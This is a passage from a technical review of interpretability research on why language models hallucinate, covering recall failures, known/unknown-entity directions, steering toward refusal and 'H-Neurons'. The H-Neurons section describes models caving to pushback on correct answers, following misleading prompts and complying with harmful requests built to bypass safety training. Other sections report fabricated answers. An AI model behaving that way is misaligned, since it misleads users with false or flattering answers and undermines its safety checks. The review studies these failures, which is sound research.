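In both extraction and enrichment failures, the subject was more closely tied to the wrong answer than to the right one. Yu and colleagues measured this by comparing the starting vectors of the names. The average scores for the wrong and right answers were 1.69 and 1.17 in extraction failures, and 0.81 and 0.47 in enrichment failures, so both ties were stronger when extraction failed. The paper's figures also show slightly more uncertainty in extraction failures, although the paper says models were less certain when enrichment failed.

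### When another wording works

A correct answer to a different wording of the question is better evidence that the model has stored the fact. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, wrote over 30,000 prompts to find facts that the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 gave in response to one wording but not another. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". Given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it answered that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

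The researchers applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt. For each type of fact, they found the layer at which the right answer most often ranked first, and they averaged these rates:

| Token they followed | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, when the model gave it | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Right answer, when the model failed to give it | 31.3% | 56.7% |
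| Wrong output, when the model gave it | 68.0% | 92.7% |

In most failures, the right answer was never the model's top candidate, and the question didn't prompt the model to recall a fact that a different wording could. In some others, the right answer rose among the candidates in the middle layers but later layers suppressed it, so the model may start to recall a fact and still not state it.

Right answers usually emerged around layer 20 of 32. A refined version of the logit lens, which trains a correction for each layer, showed that wrong outputs were often present from much earlier layers, as if the model had produced an answer before retrieving anything. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on how an output's probability changed from layer to layer, and it detected failures with 88% accuracy.

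Jiang and colleagues blame the feed-forward layers more than attention, because in failed cases these layers lowered the right answer's probability and promoted the wrong output in the last layer. Yu and colleagues mostly blame attention in a Llama 2 model of the same size. But Yu's team measured how well attention separates the right answer from the subject's other attributes, while Jiang's measured how much each component raises or lowers a given answer's probability at the end of the prompt. Both results would fit if an attention head retrieved too little information and the feed-forward layers then promoted a wrong guess.

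Many of the failures Jiang studied aren't hallucinations, including the reply about Isaac Barrow. In a sample of about 200 replies, just over half named a wrong entity, and the rest expressed uncertainty or were irrelevant. The averages therefore describe failed recall in general better than they describe confident falsehoods.

Experiments on artificial networks of linked points suggest how training could produce misleading associations. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to write paths through such networks. In one task, the prompt listed the links the model could use. Early in training, the model often used links that it had learned from other examples but that the prompt didn't list. With very little training data, it kept doing this even as the loss continued to fall.

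In another task, the model had to write paths from memory. Later in training, it began to skip steps. For example, it shortened David → John → Kim → Scott to David → Kim → Scott, inventing a direct link from David to Kim. Dai and colleagues attribute this to frequent practice on the same routes. A language model might likewise merge two true statements into a false one, but these networks of names are far simpler than ordinary text, so the experiment shows only that next-token training can have this effect.

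### Encoded but not recalled

Outsiders can't apply the logit lens to commercial models whose weights are secret. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to distinguish missing facts from failed recall by the models' behaviour alone. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts taken from Wikipedia.

One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The researchers tested it in two ways:

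- **Encoding.** The model sees the Wikipedia passage up to the bassist's name and has to complete it, or sees the passage with a question asking for the name. The fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either task.
- **Knowledge.** Two questions ask who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band he helped to form. These come without the passage. The model knows the fact only if it succeeds on all four.

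A model answered each question eight times and succeeded if more than half of its gradable answers were right. Thinking is the intermediate text that a model may write before it answers. The researchers tested knowledge with and without thinking, but always tested encoding without it. The table shows shares of all facts, except in the last column, which shows direct recall divided by encoding.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled | Encoded facts recalled directly |
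|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 6% |

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of all facts despite having encoded them (the paper's introduction gives 25–33%). Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall now limits these models more than storage does.

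They also write that making a model larger doesn't necessarily improve recall, because the share of facts that the Gemma models encoded but never recalled didn't fall with size. But the last column of the table shows that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma directly recalled 47% of the facts it had encoded, against 6% for the smallest one. The total number of recall failures stayed high because the larger models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall.

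By thinking before answering, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The questions need no chain of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues think the intermediate text mainly helps the model find a stored answer. For example, a model might write down details of a band's early history that could lead it to the band's name.

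Thinking could also help by making answers more varied, which raises the chance that at least one is right. Variety alone wouldn't explain why the models trained to think also gave the right answer more consistently. It does seem to explain the results for the three larger Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step. These models more often produced at least one right answer in eight, but less often got most of them right. The recovery figures overstate the net gain because they leave out facts that a model recalled without thinking but not with it.

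### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, drawn from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, drawn from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

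The new results suggest that strong models often store rare facts, but do worse on them because they can retrieve those facts from fewer starting points. The usual explanation, which many readers drew from the findings of Kandpal and colleagues, is that models don't store what they have seldom seen. Missing storage still matters in the three smaller Gemma models, where the recall gap was not larger than the encoding gap.

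The facts called "rare" here are only relatively rare. The researchers deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, and developers probably give Wikipedia special weight in training. No method can make a model recall the birthday of a person its training text never mentions, so high encoding scores on Wikipedia facts don't conflict with the statistical argument that models will invent facts they haven't seen.

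The other weakness is that recall depends on the direction of the question. Berglund and colleagues documented the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer which thing is B. The larger models of 2026 still show a milder form of it. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia passage and 74% when it reversed the order. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

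When the researchers offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models answered them more accurately. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But a multiple-choice question supplies the missing name. A model that has stored only the link from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson could read "Love and Money" among the options and recall Paterson from it. Thinking could help in the same way if the model writes down possible bands and checks each one.

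Direction might matter because of the steps that Geva's team traced. To answer a reverse question, the early layers have to add "Love and Money" to the vector for "Bobby Paterson", but they are rarely trained to do this because the text nearly always names the band first. The edit to Canada's capital by Niu and colleagues, which worked in only one direction, also fits this account. If the two directions are separate associations, some of what Calderon's team calls failed recall is a missing association.

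### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model needs one success in two to encode a fact but four in four to know it. Suppose it has a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others:

encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

The gap is 33 points, although the knowledge questions are no harder than the encoding tasks. GPT-5's actual figures are similar, at 95.3% and about 62%.

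The independence assumption is too strong, because a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail another. The results by direction give a better estimate. GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of its encoded facts under the full definition, but only about 17% when it had to answer just the two direct questions, so roughly half of its recall failures come from also requiring the reverse questions. Direction can't explain the rest. The direct questions ask for the same name as the encoding tasks, so GPT-5 could evidently produce some names only when given the passage.

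Success on direct questions is also almost independent of success on reverse questions, as if the two kinds were about separate facts. If they were fully independent, GPT-5 would have passed both for 0.829 × 0.74, or 61%, of its encoded facts, and it actually passed both for about 65%. This makes it harder to maintain that the answers to all four questions depend on a single stored item.

Passages in the encoding tasks average 116 words. Such a passage may help the model recall a stored fact, continue text it has memorised word for word, or narrow the possible answers enough to guess. Calderon and colleagues removed facts that seemed easy to guess, and their main results held under a much stricter threshold for success. A stronger check would give models similar passages about events after their training data ended, where any success would have to come from guessing. "Encoded" describes what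 the model does with a passage, not where anything is stored in its weights.

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons of overall success rates and found that wording made no significant difference in any of them. Jiang's team found that one wording can succeed where another fails. Both findings can be true, because a model that answers some questions only in wording A and equally many only in wording B has the same success rate with each.

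### Confabulation and semantic illusion

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose sorting errors by whether the model can answer the same question under other conditions. They change the wording, the instructions and the settings for choosing tokens, without adding hints. A question that the model first answers wrongly then gets one of three labels:

- It is a semantic illusion if any of the new attempts is right.
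- It is an expressed uncertainty if none is right and the model admits doubt at least once.
- It is a confabulation if every attempt is wrong and confident.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for arbitrary wrong answers, such as those of the model that only sometimes named the right target for sotorasib. Kim's team would call those answers semantic illusions, and would use "confabulation" only if the model never named the right target. Readers therefore can't apply one paper's results about "confabulations" to the other's.

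Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions. With ten rewordings, they labelled the errors as follows:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Answer only, plus one version that invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Most of the persistent errors moved to the last column when one version of the instructions invited the model to admit ignorance. But a single admission is enough for that label, so the change doesn't mean the model would reliably abstain.

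A single right answer is also enough for a question to count as a semantic illusion, so some cases could be lucky guesses. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right each time has a 65% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts. The actual rates were close to that 10%. Across 30 rewordings, Gemma answered the median semantic illusion correctly 17% of the time, and Llama 13%. The researchers checked that the rewordings didn't give away the answer, but this doesn't rule out guesses.

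They describe the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge a model can't reach, because further attempts may reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse. This holds only if a right answer always indicates knowledge. Lucky guesses make the rate underestimate how many facts are missing.

The labels predict which errors are easy to correct. Seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. The methods used only the original question, so this result doesn't simply follow from how the labels are defined. Still, an error is bound to be easier to correct when the model sometimes answers the question correctly.

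### How far the classifications agree

Yu's team classifies the error on one prompt, Calderon's classifies a fact, and Kim's classifies a question. The table applies their labels to five cases in which the model never expresses uncertainty.

| Case | Yu and colleagues | Calderon and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training text never stated the fact | Enrichment failure, unless the answer reaches the top 1% anyway | Encoding failure | Confabulation, unless a guess succeeds |
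| One wording works and another fails | Either type | Recall failure, if encoded | Semantic illusion |
| The model can complete the original passage but can't answer any short question | Either type | Recall failure | Confabulation |
| The model can answer direct questions but not reverse ones | Either type | Recall failure, if encoded | Confabulation, for the reverse question |
| The model answers correctly only after thinking | Not tested | Recall with thinking | Probably confabulation |

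The three schemes agree most about facts the model never saw. They also broadly agree that a model can have a fact and still get it wrong, and Jiang's team selected for such cases by comparing wordings. But a semantic illusion isn't the same as an extraction failure. A wording may fail because the early layers never retrieve the right attribute, and Yu's team would call that an enrichment failure even if another wording worked.

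The third and fourth cases matter most in practice. Kim and colleagues say that correcting confabulations probably requires outside documents or retraining, while Calderon and colleagues see the same errors as a reason to help models use what they have already stored. Supplying a document could correct the answer on either view, but only Calderon's test would show that the model might not need one.

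The published percentages don't show how much the categories overlap. Both teams tested Gemma 3 12B, which failed Calderon's encoding tasks for about 47% of the facts it didn't recall directly. Kim's team labelled 36% of errors as confabulations, averaged over Gemma and Llama. Confabulation covers missing facts and some stored ones, so its share should be larger than Calderon's if everything else were equal. But the teams used different questions and different thresholds. Kim's scheme removes a question from the confabulation category after one right answer, while Calderon's requires a majority of right answers to pass an encoding task. Running both tests on the same questions would show how many confabulations involve facts that the model can still produce when it sees the original passage.

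## What makes a model answer instead of admitting it does not know

When a language model fails to recall a fact, it may guess, or it may abstain, as Llama 2 did on the question about Isaac Barrow. Training and scoring affect how often a model abstains, but researchers have also looked inside models for what makes them guess or abstain on a particular question. Some have found directions along which a model's activations differ between familiar and unfamiliar names. Others have searched for neurons that contribute more when an answer is false.

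### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of directions from a long list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

The directions dᵢ and the constant b stay the same for every input, while the activations aᵢ change. The list has many more directions than x has numbers, but nearly all the activations are zero for any one input. The autoencoder calculates them by multiplying x by a matrix of weights, adding constants, and setting every result below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises this loss:

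loss = (squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (number of non-zero activations)

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for using two directions and 0.1 for using one, so training favours the single direction. If the model's vectors for athletes all point roughly that way, researchers could read the direction as "athlete", although neither 0.6 nor 0.8 means that by itself. In practice, they infer a direction's meaning from the texts on which it is most active.

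Steering means adding a direction to the model's own vector while it runs:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets the strength. In the example, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) changes (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6), as if the activation had risen from 5 to 7. If the model's replies then change as the direction's label predicts, researchers have evidence that the direction affects behaviour as well as reflecting it.

### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

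Ferrando and colleagues applied published autoencoders to Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two Google models from 2024 with roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata and asked each model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none right, and they dropped the rest.

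The researchers acknowledge that the labels are approximate. A model can guess a city's country from its name, or fail on the tested attributes while having others stored. Two right answers are also harder to reach for a player than for a film, because the researchers collected only three attributes for players and six for films.

They then recorded which directions were active at the last token of each name. For every direction they calculated a separation score:

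separation score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

A direction that is active on 80% of the known entities and 10% of the unknown ones scores 0.7. To find directions for unknown entities, they subtracted the known share from the unknown share. They ranked each direction by its lowest score across the four types of entity, so a direction that worked only for films would rank low. They also excluded directions active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens.

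Scores rose through the early layers of the 2B model, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The directions that worked across all four types were also in the middle layers, and the 9B model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. In the 2B model, the highest-scoring "known" direction was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The highest-scoring "unknown" direction was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

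The researchers also tested the models on 283 songs released after their training data ended. The unknown direction was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known direction was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. This is the expected pattern, but the unknown direction was inactive on almost half of the new songs in the Gemma models. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training text for other reasons.

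The directions are unlikely to simply reflect how hard tokens are to predict, although unfamiliar names do tend to consist of hard-to-predict tokens. Ferrando and colleagues compared the activations with the probability the model had given to each token in ordinary web text, and the correlations were never above 0.07.

### Steering a model towards refusal

The autoencoders were trained on base models, which had not been taught to abstain. The researchers tested whether the directions also affect the chat versions by asking them 100 questions about unknown entities. They steered the models along these directions at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase about lacking information.

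In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown direction produced almost 100% refusals for all four types of entity. It could make the model decline even a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one case the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown instead of declining. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known direction didn't reduce refusals at all.

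The researchers set the steering strength α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the vector they were changing, and a change that large can move a model's activations far from normal. The results can also be uneven. Asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the 2B model wrongly answered Berlin without steering. With steering, it declined to answer at strengths of 200, 300 and 400, but at 500 it falsely called him "a professional soccer player". *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up that extends this work from English to Arabic, reports that pushing Arabic features to three times their usual strength or more produced stray German, Spanish and Polish words.

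A second test avoids the problem of overly strong steering. The researchers changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the "unknown" direction. If that direction were (1, 0), a layer that used to add (3, 4) would now add (0, 4). Refusals in the 2B model fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction when it declines to answer. This result also suggests that post-training teaches an assistant to act on a distinction that pre-training has already produced.

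The directions also affect recall. The attention heads that extract an answer from the subject's vector gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Two such heads in the 2B model, for example, extracted words including "Clippers" and "NBA" from Kawhi Leonard's name. Ferrando and colleagues steered with the top known and unknown directions and compared each with ten random directions from the autoencoder. They counted how often the top direction changed average attention significantly more, in the expected way, than the random ones did.

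| Model | Known direction raised attention to the name | Unknown direction lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 comparisons | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the unknown direction in Gemma 2 9B, where the direction with the next-highest separation score did lower attention in 9 of 10 comparisons.

A model may describe what it has stored inaccurately even when its activations contain a signal about it. When the researchers asked, "Are you sure you know the player…? Answer yes or no", the 2B model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering shifted its scores for "yes" and "no" as expected, but adding the known direction to prompts about unknown entities had only a slight effect.

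The labels also apply to a whole entity, but users ask about single facts. A direction that tracks whether a player is familiar to the model can't show whether the model has stored his birthplace. The researchers therefore looked for another kind of direction, whose activation at the last token before the reply differs between right and wrong answers. In the older Gemma 2B assistant, the best one separated the two with an AUC of 0.73. It was also active on news reports in which the cause of a fire was under investigation or the police had not disclosed a man's condition, so it appears to represent missing information in general.

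### Default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ferrando's team found directions and tested their effects, but didn't trace the steps from an unfamiliar name to a refusal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers worked at Anthropic, so they had access to the model's weights.

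The researchers trained 30 million "features" to replace the model's feed-forward neurons. Like the directions in a sparse autoencoder, these features are rarely active, and many have a readable meaning. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activity of other features and, eventually, the score of each possible next token. They removed the minor features, grouped similar ones by hand, and tested the resulting hypothesis by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

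*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its study, reports that a group of "can't answer" features in Claude is active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this group and Claude answers. Nothing suppresses the group when the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person, so Claude declines. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess.

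A base model does not decline to answer by default, but post-training can teach it to. The resulting assistant declines unless something in the question turns refusal off.

A model can fail to admit ignorance when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, or to answer "Unknown" if it wasn't sure. Claude answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. According to the researchers, recognizing Karpathy's name suppressed Claude's default refusal, even though it couldn't recall any of his papers. It then gave a title that fits his field.

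The invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation could have arisen in the same way. Kalai has published widely, so a model may recognise his name without having stored his thesis title. But nobody has traced the three answers inside the chatbots that gave them, and two of the chatbots may work differently from Claude.

The mechanism also can't explain every hallucination. When Hu and colleagues' models chose the wrong scientist, they could often answer separate questions about both candidates. Recognition of the names would have been correct in those cases, so the error must have had another cause.

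Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample", and they say that even in those cases they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, so a graph is only a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it.

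The replacement also keeps the original attention patterns fixed, so the graphs can't explain why a head attends less to an unfamiliar name, the effect Ferrando's team measured. Both studies found that recognizing a name helps determine whether an assistant replies, and both changed replies by intervening. Neither measured how many of an assistant's ordinary hallucinations begin with false recognition.

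### H-Neurons

If a model has a signal for unfamiliar names, it might also have parts specifically involved in hallucination. Gao and colleagues searched for such parts with their TriviaQA probe and call the neurons it selected H-Neurons.

To build the probe's training data, they asked the model each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without ever saying it did not know. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".

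For each neuron and token, they measured the neuron's contribution to its layer:

contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the layer's whole output

A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.2 to a total of length 10 contributes 0.02. The researchers averaged these contributions over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. They trained a probe to give a high score only to answer tokens in false replies. They used true answers and filler words as counterexamples so that the probe would not select neurons that respond to any factual claim or to ordinary grammar.

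The probe's training loss had an extra term:

loss = prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Here wᵢ is the weight the probe gives to neuron i. Training sets most weights to exactly zero because every non-zero weight adds to the loss. The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights, so a larger contribution from one of them makes the probe more likely to predict a hallucination.

The selected neurons make up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model. These shares partly reflect λ, which the researchers tuned for each model to get the best combined result for the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with those neurons switched off. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have about the same number of feed-forward neurons, yet the method picked roughly 9 in one and 160 in the other. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons take part in hallucination.

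Each training question supplied only right answers or only wrong ones, so some of the neurons may respond to how obscure the subject is rather than to whether the answer is false.

### Over-compliance and its origin

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was running. Their hypothesis was that a model that invents an answer is going along with the user's request at the expense of the truth. They call this tendency over-compliance, and if H-Neurons promote it, changing them should affect other kinds of compliance too. They used four tests:

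- **False premises.** The user asks about something that doesn't exist, such as a cat's feathers.
- **Misleading documents.** The prompt contains a false claim, for example about Marie Curie, and a question that depends on it.
- **Pushback.** The user responds to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- **Harmful requests.** The user asks for dangerous help in a form designed to get past the model's safety training.

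Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. It rose faster in the three smaller models (average slope about 3.0) than in the three larger ones (about 2.4). If the slope means percentage points per unit of the factor, tripling the activations added about six points in the smaller models. Some curves dipped. As the factor increased, Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, gave in to pushback more often at first, then less often.

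These results show that the neurons affect more than factual recall. They are weaker evidence that over-compliance explains hallucination, because none of the four tests uses an ordinary factual question whose answer the model lacks. The test with misleading documents can also be read another way, because it counts answering from the document in the prompt as over-compliance, while Bang and colleagues would count an answer that contradicts the document as an intrinsic hallucination.

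H-Neurons seem to form in pre-training. They predict errors in the base models, and they changed relatively little when developers turned those models into assistants. The researchers ranked all neurons by how far their weights had moved, from 0 for the largest change to 1 for the smallest. If H-Neurons were typical, they would average 0.5. They averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small and more than 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, so post-training seems to have left them almost untouched only in Mistral Small.

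A base model hasn't been trained to satisfy users, so "over-compliance" can't describe what these neurons do before post-training. They might promote a plausible continuation whether or not the model has stored the fact, which would look like over-compliance after post-training. This explanation would fit the theory that pre-training produces guessing, but the measurements don't test it directly.

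### Do the neurons work on other subjects?

Gao and colleagues found that probes trained on general knowledge also detected many errors about medicine. In April 2026, Vaddi and Vaddi tested a wider range of material, using six subjects and five models. For each model, they trained a separate probe on each subject, then tested every probe on all six. The average AUC was 0.783 when the training and test subjects were the same and 0.563 when they differed, which is only slightly better than guessing.

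| Subject | Task | Average AUC on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions | 0.861 |
| Law | Identify the holding of a case | 0.796 |
| Finance | Classify the sentiment of a sentence | 0.811 |
| Science | Answer school science questions | 0.802 |
| Morality | Judge whether an action is acceptable | 0.846 |
| Programming | Decide whether code has a security flaw | 0.585 |

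They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and involves different neurons for different kinds of knowledge. The table suggests a narrower conclusion, because the subjects also differ in the task the model performs. Misjudging the tone of a financial sentence is an error, but few researchers would call it a hallucination. A probe trained on trivia that fails on sentiment may have learned something specific to factual recall, which is what a detector of false facts should learn.

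Comparing subjects within one task would separate the effect of subject from the effect of task more clearly, and a study of citations comes close to doing this. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, without web search, for references on 50 computer science topics and collected about 108,000 references. They checked each one against OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, and had another model search the web in doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

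The strongest model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but when it had to supply 15 references at once, only 8.0% were right in every field. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations for each field, using only that field's tokens.

| Field | Correct | Best or typical AUC of a probe for that field |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 13.1% | 0.935 |
| Title | 40.2% | 0.888 |
| Year | 40.6% | 0.830 |
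| Venue (journal or conference) | 38.6% | 0.824 |
| DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) | 53.5% | 0.878 |

The model made the most errors in the author field of a reference, and these errors were also the easiest to detect from its activations. When the researchers tested a probe on a field other than the one it was trained on, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, so a probe that recognises invented authors barely works on invented titles, even in the same reference.

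They then looked for neurons tied to each field among the model's 1.77 million. Amplifying the selected neurons increased hallucination and suppressing them improved accuracy, while switching off random neurons didn't produce the improvement. This is direct evidence that the selected neurons contribute to citation errors.

The failure to transfer is harder to interpret because a year is made of digits and an author list is made of names, so the activations at those tokens differ for many reasons besides truth. The result shows that a single linear probe can't detect errors at both places. The model could still have a shared signal at a position these probes didn't cover, such as just before it starts to write the reference.

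### The five-step check

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether the search for H-Neurons finds a definite set of neurons. The team used Gemma 3 4B, which Gao's team had also studied, and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They asked general, biomedical and web-search questions, and labelled a reply as true or false only if the model was right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

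Detection worked again. On Gemma 3 4B, four to nine neurons gave an AUC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ's biomedical questions and 0.628 on NQ-Open's web questions. The team then ran five checks.

| Check | Result on Gemma 3 4B | Sign of trouble, by their own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do other neurons behave almost identically? | 19 of 22 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set | More than about 30% of the set |
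| Does resampling the training data give the same set? | Two sets shared 45–69% of the neurons in either | Below 70% |
| Does a different penalty on the weights pick the same neurons? | 0–25% overlap | Below 50% |
| Does suppressing the set do more than suppressing random neurons? | TriviaQA accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, against 48.2% with random neurons | No larger effect |
| Do other datasets give the same set? | 4, 1 and 0 neurons in common between pairs of datasets | Overlap at or near zero |

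The sets failed the first three checks on every dataset. The overlap between datasets was small, but larger than chance would predict. The sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, while two random sets of 8 and 10 from the model's 348,160 would almost never share one. One neuron, number 4,146 in layer 16, recurred across datasets and in both models. Cavus and colleagues think there may be a partly shared mechanism alongside others that depend on the subject.

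Their probes also did better than chance when carried over between all three question sets. This agrees with what Gao's team found and differs from the near-failure Vaddi and Vaddi reported, probably because all three sets require the model to recall short factual answers.

The causal effects passed the team's statistical test but were small. Suppression lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for Gemma on TriviaQA and by 0.9 points for MedGemma on BioASQ. The test compared suppression with no intervention, rather than with suppressing random neurons. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 1.4 points, only one point less than the targeted suppression did. On BioASQ, it raised accuracy from 48.6% to 50.4%.

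The direction of the effect also does not fit easily with the idea that these neurons cause hallucination. If they did, suppressing them should reduce wrong answers, but the model answered fewer questions correctly. This may be because the automatic judge marked every refusal as incorrect. If suppression made the model refuse more often, its accuracy could have fallen even though it hallucinated less. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened. The experiment shows that the neurons affect the model's answers, but not that they produce the false ones.

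### Why good prediction does not establish location

Different sets of neurons can detect errors about equally well because many neurons carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on that signal. It can divide the weight in several ways:

| Weights | Sum of sizes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
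| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three versions make the same predictions, and the penalty that Gao and colleagues used, the sum of the weights' sizes, is the same for each. Real neurons are never identical, so small accidents in the training data determine which one the probe keeps, and it may drop the other even though that neuron carries the same information. A penalty on the squared weights spreads the weight over both neurons, which is why changing the penalty can produce such a different list.

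Chen, Quan and colleagues tried to allow for this when they looked for citation neurons. They combined the two penalties, a method called elastic net, and repeated the selection on different samples, keeping only the neurons that recurred. This makes it less likely that a neuron was selected by chance, but it may still merely reflect something that often accompanies errors, such as an obscure topic.

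Intervening on the selected neurons rules out pure coincidence, but by itself it can't show where the signal is located either. If many neurons carry the same signal, suppressing a few may do little because the rest still carry it. If suppression has a large effect, the neurons may be needed for something more general. Niu and colleagues raised the same objection to knowledge neurons.

The same caution applies to directions from sparse autoencoders. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction that best separated known from unknown names barely changed attention, while the second-best direction changed it more. The best indicator of unfamiliarity therefore had less influence on recall than another direction, and the model's recognition of a name evidently depends on more than one direction.

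Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, tried to get closer to causes by choosing autoencoder directions according to how strongly they favour the wrong answer over the right one:

score = activation × (direction · (output vector for the wrong token − output vector for the right token))

The score measures a direct push towards the error, because it is high when a direction raises "Rome" and lowers "Florence" on the question about the composer Conti. But the same direction would help the model answer correctly about someone born in Rome, so a high score doesn't make it a direction for hallucination.

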